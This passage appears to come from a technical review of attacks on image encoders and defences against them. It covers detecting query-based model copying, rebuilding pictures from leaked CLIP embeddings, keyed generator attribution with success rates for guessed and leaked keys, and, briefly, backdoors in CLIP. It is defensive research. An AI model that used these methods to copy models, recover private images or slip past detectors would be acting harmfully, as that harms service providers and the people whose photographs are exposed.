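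The detector raised false alarms on 0.3 per cent of honest groups. It caught every group in which a copier sent at least a quarter of the queries, 93.7 per cent when the copier's share was a tenth, and 59.0 per cent when it was a twentieth. PRADA, an older detector adapted to the same test, raised false alarms on 7.3 per cent of honest groups and caught 18.9 per cent of groups in which the copier's share was a twentieth.

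Even a twentieth of the queries is a large share for one copier on a busy service. If a service receives 10 million queries a day, someone who spreads 250,000 queries over a month sends less than 0.1 per cent of its traffic. The same service would get about 20 false alarms a day, each pointing to 1,500 queries rather than a particular customer. The method therefore works better for small services, or for groups of accounts that the provider already has reason to link. It also requires the provider to keep and analyse what its customers send. Nobody has shown that the same figures hold for pictures.

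### Rebuilding pictures from exposed embeddings

Embeddings can reveal both the encoder and the images they were computed from. In *TrustCLIP*'s threat model, the attacker obtains CLIP features sent from a phone to a cloud service or stored in a search database, then reconstructs the images using IP-Adapter with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The reconstructions preserve much of the original layout, poses and furnishings. A company that deletes customers' photographs but keeps the embeddings could therefore still expose much of what the photographs showed.

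The defence places a small network between the frozen encoder and the rest of the system. It turns the features z into z + q(z), where q starts at zero, and training minimises

task loss − λ · reconstruction loss

so that the features stay useful for the task while the rebuilt pictures get worse. The attacker's generator stays fixed during this training. For the final test, the researchers retrained it on the protected features, which gives the attacker a chance to adapt to the defence.

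They measured success with DreamSim, which approximates how different two pictures look to people. On photographs of 397 kinds of scene, the average distance between the original and rebuilt pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.80 at the strongest setting, while classification accuracy fell only from 83.4 to 82.8 per cent. Random noise of the same overall size gave a distance of 0.64 and cut accuracy to 12.5 per cent.

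Another attacker, a small convolutional decoder that uses no diffusion model, did much better. It reached a distance of 0.45 on the protected features and 0.36 on unprotected ones. Judged by the most successful attacker in each case, the defence therefore raised the distance from 0.21 to 0.45. The researchers present the decoder's result as evidence that the defence removes information regardless of the attack, but it suggests that part of the protection is specific to generators like the one used in training.

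In tests on faces, a face detector found faces in 70.2 per cent of the pictures rebuilt from ordinary CLIP features and in 19.8 per cent of those rebuilt from protected ones. But even without protection, the rebuilt faces matched the real people only slightly better than chance, so the features reveal a scene and a person's general appearance more than identity. Some of this information remains after protection. A simple classifier could still identify hair colour from the protected features 89.9 per cent of the time, down from 91.4 per cent.

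Protection was weaker in a vision-language model, where the distance rose from 0.32 to 0.39. On one benchmark, counting scores fell by 14.5 per cent and text-reading scores by 12.2 per cent. A stronger version raised the distance to 0.62 but lowered the score on MM-Vet, a test of mixed abilities, from 33.8 to 27.8. These losses would most affect users who need fine detail.

### Keyed detectors and guessed keys

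A secret key is easier to withhold than an encoder because it is small and the rest of the system can be public. *SPRINT* (Yao and Juarez) uses such a key to identify which generator made a picture. Earlier detectors look for traces that each generator leaves, but an attacker who has the detector can alter a picture to change which generator it names. Against one public detector that was 98.4 per cent accurate, such attacks hid the true source every time and made the detector name a wrong generator of the attacker's choice 99.3 per cent of the time.

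SPRINT's key selects 32 of the 196,608 colour values in a 256 × 256 picture. For each generator, the verifier trains a network to predict those values from the picture. Each network predicts best on pictures from its own generator, so the verifier attributes a new picture to the generator whose network makes the smallest error. With 12 face generators, the attribution was correct 99.2 per cent of the time.

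Following Kerckhoffs's principle, the threat model assumes that the attacker knows the method and all the candidate generators but not the key. The attacker can build detectors with guessed keys and run projected gradient descent on them. A random guess shares on average only 32 × 32 / 196,608 ≈ 0.005 positions with the real key, so the guessed detectors check almost entirely different values. Yao and Juarez also tested attacks in which some or all of the key's positions had leaked. The table gives the attacks' success rates in per cent.

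| Positions leaked | True source hidden | Chosen wrong source named |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 32 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 8 of 32 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 16 of 32 | 16.4 | 3.2 |
| 24 of 32 | 28.6 | 5.5 |
| 32 of 32 | 68.9 | 36.9 |

The last row may understate the effect of a full leak, because the attacker in that row has the positions but must still train their own prediction networks. An attacker who had also stolen the verifier's networks would probably do better.

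Hiding part of an ordinary detector was much less effective. When Yao and Juarez concealed 31 of the 63 measurements in a public method, its accuracy fell from 93.6 to 77.1 per cent and attackers still hid the true source 76.1 per cent of the time. SPRINT's key changes the detector's task, so detectors built without the key are poor surrogates.

The attacker in these tests never saw the real detector's results. A public website that identifies the source of any uploaded picture would provide them, and an attacker could then test alterations one by one or train a copy of the detector. Keeping the key secret therefore also requires controlling who can query the detector.

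If the key leaks, the verifier can choose a new one and train new networks, which requires only fresh pictures from each generator. Alterations made for the old key should work little better against the new networks than those made with a guessed key. SPRINT adds nothing to the pictures, so old ones need no change. Adapter Shield's password lacks this advantage because its effect is already in the published picture.

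A company cannot recall weights it has released. It can delete its own copy, but others keep theirs, and pictures altered using those weights remain dangerous to every service that still uses the encoder. Applying a secret transformation to a public encoder's embeddings does not make it safe either, because this has the same limitation as any defence placed after the encoder. To be useful, the secret transformation would have to change how the encoder processes the picture.

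### The case for open release

Withholding components makes attacks less reliable, and attackers often need larger, more visible changes to succeed. A provider that withholds an encoder can also still publish it later, whereas publication can't be undone. These benefits are greatest when the encoder isn't closely related to any public model and the interface doesn't return embeddings. They shrink quickly if the provider sells the embeddings or builds the encoder from a public model.

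Open release lets people outside the company find and repair weaknesses. FARE was possible because its developers could download CLIP and continue training it. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, built their defence from two downloaded encoders that they trained on altered pictures, plus a third trained privately on ordinary ones. The system favours whichever encoder is most confident about a picture. They cite an earlier method that raised accuracy under attack from 35.6 to 62.3 per cent but cut accuracy on ordinary pictures from 82.0 to 68.7 per cent. In one of their own tests, on CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 93 per cent. Their design also shows that a defender can mix open and withheld components, hardening the public ones and keeping one private.

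Someone can also plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, in an encoder during training. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) points out that companies using an encoder find a backdoor much harder to fix if they can't access the encoder's parameters or gradients.

Withholding components also makes it harder for people to protect their own pictures. Tools such as IDProtector compute protective noise with public encoders, so the owner of a picture, like an attacker, has to rely on the noise transferring to a closed generator.

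There is a strong case for disclosing the use of an encoder that is already public, because secrecy gives little protection against attackers and makes testing much harder. A provider could give a new encoder's weights to selected researchers first and publish them later if the tests go well. This would allow white-box tests while preserving the option to withhold the weights, though outsiders would have to trust the provider's choice of researchers.

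### Matching tests to assumptions

Each assumption about what an attacker can access needs its own test. A provider that relies on several restrictions should also test against an attacker who combines the routes that remain open, for example by starting from a public encoder and training it on the service's answers.

| What the provider assumes | Test required |
|---|---|
| The attacker has the public encoder | White-box attack that takes every defence into account |
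| The layers behind a public encoder are private | White-box attack on the encoder, judged by the system's final output |
| The encoder is a private version of a public one | Transfer from the public parent and from an ensemble, at several stages of training |
| The encoder has no public relative | Transfer from a varied ensemble, including adversarially trained encoders |
| The attacker sees only pictures or text | The same transfer test, and an attempt to train a copy on those outputs |
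| The attacker sees embeddings, exact or degraded | Copying with repeated queries, noise removal and several accounts, then an attack on the original; also reconstruction of pictures with several kinds of decoder |
| The attacker cannot send enough queries unnoticed | Copying at the permitted rate, with the queries spread over accounts and mixed with ordinary traffic |
| The attacker lacks a secret key | Attacks with guessed, partly leaked and fully leaked keys, with and without access to the system's verdicts |
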